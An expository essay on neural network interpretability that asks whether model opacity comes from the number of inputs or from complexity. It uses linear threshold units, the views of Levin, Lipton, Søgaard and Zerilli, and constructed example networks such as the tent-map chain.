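# Why linear models with many inputs are opaque: dimensionality versus complexity

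## Linear threshold units and the ways a model can be opaque

A linear threshold unit is a rule for sorting cases into two groups. It multiplies each number that describes a case by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a rule of this kind in 1943 as a model of a nerve cell. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added a procedure for learning the weights from examples. He called the result the perceptron, and many writers now use that word for the unit itself. Artificial neural networks, including those behind chatbots and image generators, consist of many similar units connected to each other.

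Researchers commonly describe neural networks as opaque. A model is opaque when a competent person can inspect it and still not grasp why it gives the outputs it does. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, distinguishes this opacity from trade secrecy and from a lay reader's lack of training, since it remains for a network's own developers, who know how every unit works but cannot say why the system does what it does. Most explanations attribute this opacity to the network's complexity, but Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, attributes it to the number of inputs. The disagreement is hard to judge without first explaining how a linear threshold unit works and specifying which of their several meanings "complexity" and "opaque" have.

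### The unit and its boundary

Write the inputs as x₁, x₂ and so on, the weights as w₁, w₂ and so on, and the threshold as t. The rule is:

output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

The sum runs over all the inputs, and mathematicians shorten it to w·x. Its value for a given case is the unit's score.

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: years in the current job (x₁) and savings in thousands of pounds (x₂). The lender approves a loan if 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 12. Someone with three years in the job and £1,000 saved scores 6 + 3 = 9 and is refused. With £3,000 saved, the same person scores 15 and gets the loan. On a graph with years running across and savings running up, the applicants who score exactly 12 lie on a straight line. The line slopes down from 4 on the savings axis, since a person with no time in the job needs £4,000, to 6 on the years axis. Applicants on or above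 the line are approved, so the graph shows the whole rule. The weights set the slope, so that three more years in the job make up for £2,000 less in savings, and changing the threshold shifts the line without turning it.

Inputs can also be yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 and 0. In Levin's example, x₀ + x₁ ≥ 1.5, the total reaches the threshold only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes logical AND. The four possible input pairs are the corners of a square, and the boundary line separates (1, 1) from the other three.

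The input dimension, d, is how many numbers a model receives for each case. The lender's rule has d = 2. Adding income as a third input makes the boundary a flat plane in three-dimensional space. For any d, the boundary is called a hyperplane, and it consists of the cases that score exactly t. Large values of d are common. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?*, an illustrated guide to neural networks, uses grey-scale pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, with one number for each pixel. That makes d = 2,500, so each picture is a point in 2,500-dimensional space. A linear threshold unit for such pictures would use the lender's formula with 2,500 terms instead of two.

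### From one unit to a network

A parameter is a number that training fixes, such as a weight or a threshold. A single unit with d inputs has d + 1 of them. (Some authors replace the threshold with a "bias", which is the threshold with its sign reversed. The count stays the same.)

A single unit cannot compute some functions, and the standard example is XOR, "one or the other but not both". The two cases that should get a 1 are at opposite corners of the square, the two that should get a 0 are at the other corners, and no straight line separates the two pairs. Three units together can compute XOR. An OR unit outputs 1 if x₀ + x₁ ≥ 0.5, and an AND unit outputs 1 if x₀ + x₁ ≥ 1.5. A final unit gives the OR unit's output a weight of 1 and the AND unit's output a weight of −1, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0.5.

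This is a small neural network. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the original inputs and the final output are hidden layers, and a network with at least two of them counts as deep. Most units in modern networks compute the same weighted sum but can output values other than 0 and 1. The most common type, the rectified linear unit, outputs 0 when the sum is below its threshold and the difference when the sum is above it. The input dimension of a unit in the middle of a network is therefore the width of the previous layer, meaning the number of units in it. Levin notes that widths of 4,096 or more are common.

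### What "complexity" can mean

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parameters. Quanta Magazine's guide ends by noting that with billions or trillions of parameters, it is very difficult to know what the different parts of a network are doing. Another measure is the number of layers, which is roughly the number of stages in a calculation. Neither measure is determined by the number of inputs. A single unit with 2,500 inputs has 2,501 parameters, the same number as a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 625 units and one output unit. Yet everything the network does can be plotted on a sheet of graph paper.

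Two inputs interact when the effect of one on a model's score depends on the value of the other. The lender's rule has no interactions, because an extra year in the job adds 2 points to anybody's score. Those 2 points will change the decision for an applicant on 11 and not for an applicant on 5, but only because the decision depends on a threshold. The score itself is a plain sum. In XOR, the effect of each input depends entirely on the other. Switching x₀ from 0 to 1 turns the answer on if x₁ is 0 and off if x₁ is 1. A modeller can also include an interaction as an input. Levin supplies the product x₀x₁ as a third input, and a plane then separates the XOR cases, so one unit is enough. Whether a model counts as free of interactions therefore depends on which inputs the modeller has given it.

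Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest full description, the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. Describing a unit with 10,000 unrelated weights takes about 10,000 numbers, but one sentence is enough to describe a unit that outputs 1 when at least half of its 10,000 yes-or-no inputs are 1.

The training process can also be opaque. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) apply the natural sciences' notion of a complex system to the way a network's weights change during training. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update affects the next, and the path the weights take depends on the training data. They use these features to explain why nobody fully understands how a network has learned, which they treat as a separate question from why a trained network makes the predictions it does. Levin's claim is about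 trained networks, whose weights no longer change.

Some authors count dimension as complexity. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for teams that build AI systems, lists "non-complexity" as a property of interpretable models and defines it partly as having few features. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) gives the number of terms as the standard measure of model complexity in statistics. If dimension counts as complexity, a linear unit with ten thousand inputs is complex by definition, and it makes no sense to attribute its opacity to dimension rather than complexity. The distinction makes sense only if complexity means something else, such as layers, interactions, or parameters beyond those that come with each input.

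### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

"Opaque" also needs a definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take a case and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacity is so limited that people's standards can differ by only several orders of magnitude. For some models, the answer also depends on whether we measure the size of the whole model or the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, for example, while any one case passes through only a handful. A linear threshold unit has no such shortcut, because every weight enters every score unless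 some weights or inputs are zero.

A model is decomposable if a person can understand each input, weight and step on its own, as with "2 points for each year in the job". A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed is not decomposable. Lipton also warns against reading too much into single weights. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

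Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton says that one can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, and that no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. The claim about linear models holds for the usual statistical fitting methods but not for Rosenblatt's original procedure, which stops at any boundary that separates the examples.

Lipton concludes that no family of models is transparent by nature. A sufficiently high-dimensional linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could each be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Having many inputs makes a linear model lose simulatability, but it doesn't change what people know about training, and the model stays decomposable as long as each input still means something. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, similarly holds that one can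 still inspect such a model, but not all at once.

Other authors tend not to separate the causes. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms are "not that interpretable anymore", which leaves unclear whether the number of features or the interactions cause the problem. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classes linear models as inherently interpretable, then adds that people struggle to see how much individual inputs matter when the inputs are high-dimensional or low-level. Pixel inputs are both, but a single pixel's weight would mean little to anyone even if there were only six pixels.

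### Picturing, calculating and giving a reason

Someone who understands the lender's rule can picture its boundary, calculate its answer for a new applicant, and give a reason for a decision. These feel like a single ability when the rule has two inputs, but people lose them at different points as the number of inputs grows.

As a linear model gains inputs, people first lose the ability to picture it, and this happens after only a few inputs. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, argues that nobody can really imagine the hyperplane of a linear model with five features. That alone does not make a model opaque, since any nurse could use pen and paper to work out a medical score with five yes-or-no items and whole-number points.

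A person can still calculate the output by hand when there are many more inputs. At ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, the lender's rule takes twenty seconds, a unit with 2,500 inputs takes about seven hours, and a unit with 10,000 inputs takes more than a day. The individual steps get no harder, so a patient clerk would arrive at the right answer, quite possibly without knowing what had decided it.

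Giving a reason for a prediction is a separate problem. In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post that preceded the paper, Lipton imagines a model that predicts diabetes. If it has few inputs, we can say that it predicted a high risk because of the patient's sugar intake and body mass index, and that regular exercise lowered the risk slightly. If it has a million inputs and the evidence is spread across all of them, naming a few prominent ones may misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. The spread of the evidence matters as much as the number of inputs, because a short reason would still be a good one if three of the million inputs supplied nearly all of the score.

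### The claim

Levin's paper is mostly about what threshold units can do in high-dimensional spaces, and it discusses human understanding only briefly. In the conclusion, Levin writes, as one of several implications, that the opacity of neural networks is "a consequence of dimensionality rather than complexity". The example is a single perceptron with ten thousand inputs. Its function is only linear, but nobody's spatial intuition is good enough to follow what it does. This example is the only direct argument for the claim, and as worded it concerns only whether people can picture what the unit does.

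The argument contains a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim is that if a single unit keeps the same rule, one weighted sum and one threshold, while the number of inputs d increases, at some point a competent person who can see every weight will no longer grasp why the unit gives the outputs it gives. The broad claim is that networks are opaque because of how many inputs they and their units take, not because of their parameters, layers or interactions. The narrow claim could be true and the broad one false. If a wide linear unit is opaque, then opacity does not require layers or interactions, but these might still make a network much more opaque. The single unit also cannot show whether inputs or parameters cause the opacity, because the two increase together.

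The more common view is that a model is opaque because of the function it computes. Fleisher attributes opacity to the complexity of that function and to the fact that training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. In a deep network, it is often unclear what any unit or layer contributes to the result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also gives complexity beyond our comprehension as one of the main reasons models are black boxes. It traces the idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations with more relevant steps than a human can follow. This criterion concerns the number of steps, so a model with no hidden layers might well meet it by performing ten thousand multiplications in a row.

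The two views differ over a linear threshold unit with ten thousand meaningful inputs. Anyone can read off exactly what each weight contributes, which is what Fleisher finds missing in deep networks, but on Levin's view the unit is already opaque. The difference matters in practice because replacing a network with a linear model can cure opacity caused by layers and interactions, but achieves little against opacity caused by the number of inputs until somebody also cuts the inputs.

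## Inputs, parameters and layers varied one at a time

A single linear threshold unit cannot separate the effect of inputs from that of parameters, because it gains one parameter with every input. (Making all the weights equal, as in a majority vote, would break the link, but training hardly ever produces such a unit.)

Many authors do not try to separate dimensionality from complexity. Burrell's 2016 list of the sources of opacity combines scale and complexity in a single entry, according to the summary in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) attributes the opacity of trained deep networks largely to high dimensionality and nonlinearity together, and to the partly random process that sets their weights.

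In a network, the numbers of inputs, parameters and layers can vary almost independently. A designer can add more than a million parameters without changing the inputs, or build a thirty-layer network with one input and fewer than two hundred parameters. We can therefore change one quantity at a time, but we also need a way to decide whether the change has made the model opaque.

### Søgaard's test

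In 2023, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen proposed a test of whether a given property makes a model opaque. He starts with a small model that people agree is transparent, adds the property, and checks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, the property is sufficient for opacity, although other properties may be sufficient too. The reverse test, removing a property from a deep network and checking whether the network becomes transparent, would work only if opacity had a single cause. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

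He uses two kinds of starting model. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions. A Naive Bayes classifier calculates from the training data how much more often each feature occurs in one class than in the other, and multiplies these ratios as if the features were independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier is in effect a linear threshold unit whose weights a person could find by counting.

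Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data led to its parameters. Stein and Raidl's "learning opacity" is broader than training-opacity. Levin's claim is about inference-opacity.

Søgaard applies the test to five properties that other authors have blamed:

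| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Has a boundary that is not flat | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Has parameters with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

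He rules out most of these properties as sources of opacity by pointing to a small model that has the property and that nobody finds puzzling. A small Naive Bayes classifier works with continuous probabilities. Small decision trees are nonlinear, and so are simple tax systems, where the rate changes at a threshold much as the slope of a rectified linear unit does. On instrumentality, he compares a hidden unit that combines two inputs to mass, which is the product of volume and density. Using mass as shorthand in a formula for momentum doesn't make the formula obscure.

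Incrementality makes even a network with two parameters training-opaque, because thousands of examples may have shifted each parameter, and the result can depend on their order. But this history doesn't affect inference-opacity. If, by an extraordinary coincidence, a network's random starting weights equaled the weights that another network reached by training, the two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand.

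That leaves size, by which Søgaard means the number of parameters. His example is a Naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A 50-word review may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. One can explain these verdicts, crudely, by saying that the positive words outweigh the negative ones. As reviews get longer, they contain too many relevant words to hold in short-term memory, and one can no longer explain the verdict this way. Søgaard expects many machine learning researchers to object that a huge Naive Bayes classifier is not opaque, since its inputs act independently and one can inspect the weights one by one. He answers that this helps only when a few weights determine the result, which is not the case for many problems.

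The example does not quite support his conclusion, because the review grows while the classifier can stay the same. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, the classifier has about 50,000 weights whether the review is six words long or six thousand, and its classification of the six-word review remains easy to explain. The argument is about how many inputs are active in a single case. Parameter count matters only indirectly, because a linear model with few weights cannot have many different active inputs. Søgaard's best argument for size is therefore closer to Levin's position than to the view that parameters cause opacity.

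The test also relies on intuition. Søgaard does not measure whether anyone understands the enlarged models, and he admits that many experts would at first disagree with him about the most important one. His bold hypothesis, drawn from this test, is that no small model is inference-opaque. He has found no counterexample in the literature, though he does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause. If "small" means "having few parameters", constructed networks can test the hypothesis.

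### A million extra parameters that change nothing

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. A hypothetical network for these pictures has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output. Its hidden units have no nonlinear step, so each passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Not counting thresholds, the network has 784 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,785,000 weights.

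A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so nearly all of these weights are redundant. For example, with two inputs, let the hidden units be h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, and let the output be 2h₁ + h₂. Substituting gives 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₁ − x₂ = 5x₁ + 3x₂, which reduces six weights to two. In the same way, the large network reduces to 784 weights, one for each pixel. Computing them backwards from the output takes 1,784,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. With a threshold at the end, the result is a linear threshold unit with d = 784.

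The calculation removes both hidden layers and more than 99.9 per cent of the weights without changing the function. If the remaining unit is still opaque, the removed parameters and layers cannot be the reason. This favours Levin's claim over the view that parameters or layers cause opacity, at least for networks without nonlinear steps.

The case also raises a problem for Søgaard's idea of size. If we count parameters as they stand, the same function is very large before the multiplication and much smaller after it. He could reply that a competent expert would multiply the network out, so a model's size should be that of the smallest equivalent model. This seems reasonable, but for a linear function whose weights follow no pattern, the smallest equivalent model has one weight per input and a bias. Its size is then the input dimension plus one, and Søgaard and Levin would agree about linear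 models.

Multiplying out the weights explains a linear network's function but not its hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that linear networks with very different hidden layers can compute the same function. Any reversible linear transformation can be applied to the hidden units' values and undone in the next set of weights without changing the output. In a task that links items to positions in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden values in the shape of an elephant, and the network still did the task perfectly. Someone trying to understand such a network from its hidden units could spend a long time on patterns unrelated to the task. Braun and colleagues also found that this freedom in the hidden layer remains if the network has to generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs, but largely disappears if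 it has to tolerate noise in its weights.

Redundant layers also affect training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes deep linear networks as linear in their inputs but highly nonlinear in their parameters. During training, these networks behave in many ways like ordinary deep networks. They go through sudden transitions and tend to learn some components of a task well before others. Extra linear layers can therefore make training harder to understand, even though the finished function is still a single weighted sum. This supports Søgaard's decision to treat the two kinds of opacity separately.

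### Ten hidden layers on two inputs

The next network keeps its nonlinear steps but has only two inputs. It has ten hidden layers of 100 rectified linear units each, and one output unit. Counting thresholds, the first hidden layer has 300 parameters, each of the other nine has 10,100, and the output unit has 101. The network therefore has 91,301 parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the unit for 784 pixels has.

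Even so, anyone with a computer can plot what this network does. They choose a range for each input, run the network on a grid of, say, 1,000 by 1,000 points, and colour each point by its output. If the network were used to decide the loans of the previous section, an applicant could find their point on the plot, see whether it falls in the approved area, and read off how much more savings they would need to change the answer. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an essay on visualising networks, recommends this method, described there as looking at how the network classifies every possible data point. One of its example networks uses four hidden layers to separate two tangled spirals. The essay holds that one can understand such networks completely, but its networks have only a few units in every layer, so the hidden layers are easy to draw as well.

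This case supports Levin, since a person can still see what a network with 91,301 parameters and ten layers does when it has only two inputs. It also counts against Søgaard's claim that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, if a plot is enough to explain why an input gets its output. His hypothesis about small models is not contradicted, because the network is not small.

A plot can explain a network's answers in the sense that it shows which combinations of inputs lead to them. That may be enough for an applicant, but the plot does not show how the hidden layers arrive at those answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated how much these two kinds of understanding can differ. It studied networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. The coordinates determine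 the distance, so there are only two independent inputs, and a single picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so one can draw each unit as a picture too.

In one example, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that have the same layers and draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. They trained the second in the conventional way, starting from new random weights, until it drew the skull. In the evolved network, many units had symmetrical patterns, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. The conventionally trained network contained a disorderly patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing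 its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a butterfly and found a way to train tidier networks. They trained a second network to reconstruct the first one's hidden values from a compressed version, and trained the first network both to draw the butterfly and to make that reconstruction easy. The first network's output hardly changed, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's shape much more closely.

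The two skull networks have the same inputs, layers and nominal number of parameters, and they draw the same picture, yet one is much easier to follow than the other. None of these counts can explain the difference. Explaining it by size again requires a measure other than the number of parameters, such as the number of distinct hidden patterns. The evolved network is smaller by that measure, since only 24 of its hidden patterns are new and the rest are repeats. The result also limits Levin's claim, because having few inputs makes a network's behaviour visible without making its working understandable. Kumar and colleagues agree with Levin about behaviour. They say that nobody could draw the equivalent picture for a large language model, because its inputs and outputs have too many dimensions.

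### One input and half a billion peaks

Two inputs do not guarantee a readable plot, and neither does one. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, as in a rectified linear unit. The tent map is the function

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, so its graph looks like a tent.

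Applying the map twice produces a graph with two peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the output of the first application rises from 0 to 1, so the second application produces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the output of the first application falls from 1 to 0, and the second application produces another tent. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) shows that the same thing happens with any function that rises once from 0 to 1 and falls once back to 0. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so k applications produce 2^(k−1) peaks. Thirty applications produce 2^29, or 536,870,912.

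As a network, this has thirty hidden layers of two units each and 181 parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why the construction needs so few parameters. The tent map's output always lies between 0 and 1, so it can be fed into another copy of the same module. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the number of straight pieces in the graph grows exponentially. A network with only one hidden layer would need a separate unit for each bend, or more than a billion in total.

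No one can usefully plot the whole function. Printed at 300 dots per inch, with two dots for each peak, the plot would need a strip of paper about 90 kilometres long. The strongest version of Levin's broad claim is that only the number of inputs can take a network beyond human intuition. This network is a counterexample, because it has a single input and few parameters, and its layers alone create the peaks.

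It is less clear that the network is opaque. A person can calculate any output in a few minutes by applying the map thirty times. A formula that Telgarsky (2015) proved in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* also implies a shortcut. After k applications of the map, the output is twice the distance from 2^(k−1)x to the nearest whole number. With three applications and x = 0.3, for example, 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is 0.2 from the nearest whole number, so the output is 0.4. Applying the map step by step gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Anyone who knows this rule understands the thirty-layer network completely, although someone who had only the list of 181 parameters would first have to notice the repetition. This case is consistent with Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque.

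The network becomes harder to explain if the tip of the tent is in a different place in each layer, with no pattern, such as 0.37 in one and 0.81 in the next. The network still has one input and 181 parameters, and the number of peaks still doubles with every layer. But the shortcut no longer works, because it depended on all the tents being identical. One can still calculate any single output in thirty steps, but can only explain why inputs in general get the outputs they do by describing those steps. This is at least a plausible example of a small model that is inference-opaque.

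Søgaard anticipates this kind of objection. His example of two thresholded steps in a row is easy to trace by hand. The result is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. He accepts that a long enough chain would be opaque, but says that length is a matter of size. He gives the same answer about chains with high-dimensional inputs, because he counts dimensionality as size too. These replies save his hypothesis only if he gives up his definition of size as the number of parameters. The network of irregular tents has fewer than a quarter as many parameters as a linear threshold unit for 784 pixels. If parameters, inputs and the length of a chain all count as size, it is hard to imagine an opaque model that would not count as large.

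The tent networks are also very unusual. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that adding a little random noise to a tent network's weights and thresholds destroys most of the peaks. They also proved that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of straight pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. In networks they trained on MNIST, the average stayed close to one piece per unit. At that rate, a typical network with 60 hidden units would have about 60 pieces along a line, while the tent network has over a billion.

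Hanin and Rolnick (2019) extended the result to more inputs in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They estimated that a typical network of N units with n inputs divides the input space into about Nⁿ/n! regions when N is much larger than n, and the network computes a single linear function in each region. The estimate does not depend on the number of layers. For the two-input network with ten hidden layers, N is 1,000 and the estimate is about 500,000 regions. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives a far larger upper limit for the worst case, which grows as the width raised to the power of inputs times layers. For this network, that limit is 100^20, or 10^40. Training does not seem to bring networks near such limits. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of 96 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, the number of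 regions rose above the predicted 4,608, but only by a small factor.

These results partly restore Levin's claim for ordinary networks. The formula for the typical number of regions has the number of inputs in its exponent and does not include the number of layers. With two inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can produce at most 500,501 regions. With 784 inputs, the same layer can produce about 10^301.

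Still, the number of regions does not measure opacity. A network with 784 inputs and five hidden units has 3,931 parameters and at most 32 regions. A network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units has about as many parameters, 4,001, and up to 500,501 regions. The second network's function is more intricate, but it is easier to survey because a person can plot a function of two inputs.

### Zerilli's objection and Søgaard's reply

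Zerilli does not accept that a large linear model and a neural network are opaque in the same way. He distinguishes three degrees of access. A model is fathomable if a person can work through all of it, which Lipton calls being simulatable. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only one piece at a time. It is tractable if its operations are precisely defined and computable, as they are in every model, including the largest neural network.

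On Zerilli's view, a linear model that gains many inputs stops being fathomable but remains intelligible, because the only obstacles to understanding it are practical limits on attention and working memory. Deep networks are only tractable. He says they are inscrutable to the extent that they model nonlinear relationships and take in very large numbers of features, because it is then practically impossible to disentangle the effects of "multiple input interactions". He calls this an opacity in principle, but the reason he gives is a practical one, so deep networks may differ from linear models only in degree.

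Søgaard replies with a counterexample to the claim that intelligibility requires linearity. The example is a small Naive Bayes classifier with an added rule that outputs "confident" if the classifier's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined model is nonlinear, because high and low probabilities produce the same output, but nobody would have trouble understanding it.

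Søgaard's counterexample refutes the view that nonlinearity is always enough to make a model unintelligible, but Zerilli probably does not hold that view. His table of models lists random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, though both are nonlinear. His account of deep networks mentions very large numbers of features as well as nonlinearity, and the counterexample has only a handful of features.

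In his other reply, Søgaard points out that one can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree that computes the same function, and that most people regard decision trees as transparent. If every network is unintelligible, he argues, then so are decision trees, and the only way out of the paradox is to say that small trees are intelligible and enormous ones are not. This is a good argument that size matters, but the relevant size is that of the tree, and we can infer very little about it from the number of parameters in the network. A tree needs a separate branch for each linear piece of the function, so the thirty-layer tent network, with its 181 parameters, would become a tree with more than a billion branches.

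Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) take a third position in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that adding complexity makes a model's output harder to understand but never less explainable. If an output follows from a few premises, it is explained, and it would still be explained if we replaced one of those premises with a thousand smaller ones that together implied it. They define interpreting a model as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. Multiplying out the 1,785,000-weight network does this by turning a very long explanation into a shorter one that is equally exact. Their distinction makes the dispute about understanding rather than explainability, but leaves open whether inputs, parameters or nonlinearity do most to prevent understanding.

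### Counting the possible interactions

Zerilli's mention of input interactions suggests a way to test his view against Søgaard's. Two inputs form only one pair, so a network with two inputs has at most one interaction between them, however many layers and parameters it has. With 784 inputs, there are 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 possible pairs and 80,007,984 possible groups of three.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how many pairs of inputs may interact. The two-input network with ten hidden layers has 91,301 parameters and one possible pair. A network with 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 116 rectified linear units has 91,177 parameters, and all 306,936 pairs may interact. By Søgaard's measure the two networks are almost the same size. The two-input network can be shown on a plot, but the 784-input network would be very hard for anyone to understand, even though it has nine fewer hidden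 layers.

Nonlinearity is not a reliable guide to opacity either. The two-input network is thoroughly nonlinear, but this hardly makes its behaviour harder to see. A model can even combine many inputs with nonlinearity and have no interactions, for example if it passes each of 784 inputs through its own curve and adds up the results. A person could inspect this model one input at a time, as Zerilli says they could inspect a linear model, by looking at 784 graphs. This method fails when inputs interact. If we add a term for every pair of pixels to a linear model, it has 307,720 weights instead of 784, and to know what a single pixel does, a person must consult that pixel's own weight, 783 other weights and the values of the other 783 pixels.

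The number of possible pairs does not measure how hard the interactions are to follow. A single rectified linear unit connected to all 784 pixels makes every pair interact, because each pixel affects the output only when the unit is on, and whether it is on depends on all the other pixels. But all these interactions depend on one weighted sum and one threshold, so the unit is barely more complicated than a linear threshold unit. With 116 such units, 116 different sums can switch a pixel's influence on or off, and later layers can combine them. A two-input network has only one interaction, but that interaction can be very intricate, as it would be in a two-input version of the tent network.

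The number of inputs limits how many interactions a model can have, while its units and layers determine which interactions occur and how complicated they are. A purely linear model has none, however many inputs it has. Levin's broad claim leaves out this difference between a wide linear unit and a deep network with the same inputs. Søgaard's parameter count does not capture it either, since the linear network with 1,785,000 weights has no interactions and a nonlinear network a fraction of its size can have hundreds of thousands.

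## Why a boundary in many dimensions cannot be pictured

Levin's example of an opaque model is a single unit with ten thousand inputs. Its boundary is flat, which is about the simplest shape a boundary can have. We cannot picture it, partly because drawings have only two or three dimensions and partly because flat boundaries in many dimensions have properties that we would not expect from such drawings.

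### Slices and projections

The boundary has one dimension fewer than the number of inputs. It is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and has 783 dimensions for 784. The list of weights can be read as an arrow perpendicular to the boundary, because moving along the boundary leaves the score unchanged. The distance from a case to the boundary is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by the arrow's length.

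Drawing a boundary with more than three inputs requires slices or projections. A slice fixes one input and shows the others. Suppose the lender in the earlier example also considers income in thousands of pounds (x₃), and approves a loan if 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 30. At an income of £18,000 the rule becomes 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 12, which is the original line. At £24,000 it becomes 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6, a parallel line closer to the origin. Each slice shows the correct decisions and true distances for applicants with that income, but nothing about applicants with other incomes.

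A projection keeps all the applicants but drops the income axis. Two applicants who each have three years in the job and £1,000 saved have 9 points each before income. The lender approves the one who earns £21,000 and refuses the one who earns £20,000, but both land on the same spot on the graph. Approved and refused applicants therefore overlap, and no line separates them, although a plane did when income was included.

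*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults of projections: different points can land in the same place, distances change, and nobody can recover the original case from the drawing. Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that we cannot see a high-dimensional model without first reducing its dimensions, and that this reduction is already an interpretation. Offert accepts that a mathematical result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss limits the distortion. But the usual form of their guarantee needs hundreds of dimensions for a thousand points, even if we allow large errors in the distances, so it does not help with drawing in two dimensions.

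One projection does preserve a linear unit's answers. If we plot only the score of each case, the boundary becomes a single point on a line, with all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. This shows what the unit answered, but not how the inputs produced the answer. (A display of all the weights loses nothing, but it shows the formula and not the boundary.)

Slices become less useful as inputs are added. Showing ten income levels takes ten graphs, a fourth input with ten levels makes it 100, and 784 inputs would take 10^782. For a linear unit, the lines in all the graphs for a given pair of inputs are parallel, and each line's position depends on the combined contribution of the other 782 inputs.

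Slices can also make the boundary look much farther away than it is. Suppose that all 784 weights are 1 and that a picture scores 7 points below the threshold. The arrow's length is √784 = 28, so the boundary is only 7/28 = 0.25 away if all the pixels can change. In a slice where only two pixels vary, the nearest boundary point is 7/√2 = 4.95 away, about 20 times as far. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, changing two pixels can add at most 2 points, so the slice contains no boundary.

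Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing slices in which the boundary is close. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's classification, then for the smallest such change at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. In a conventionally trained network, the changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction.

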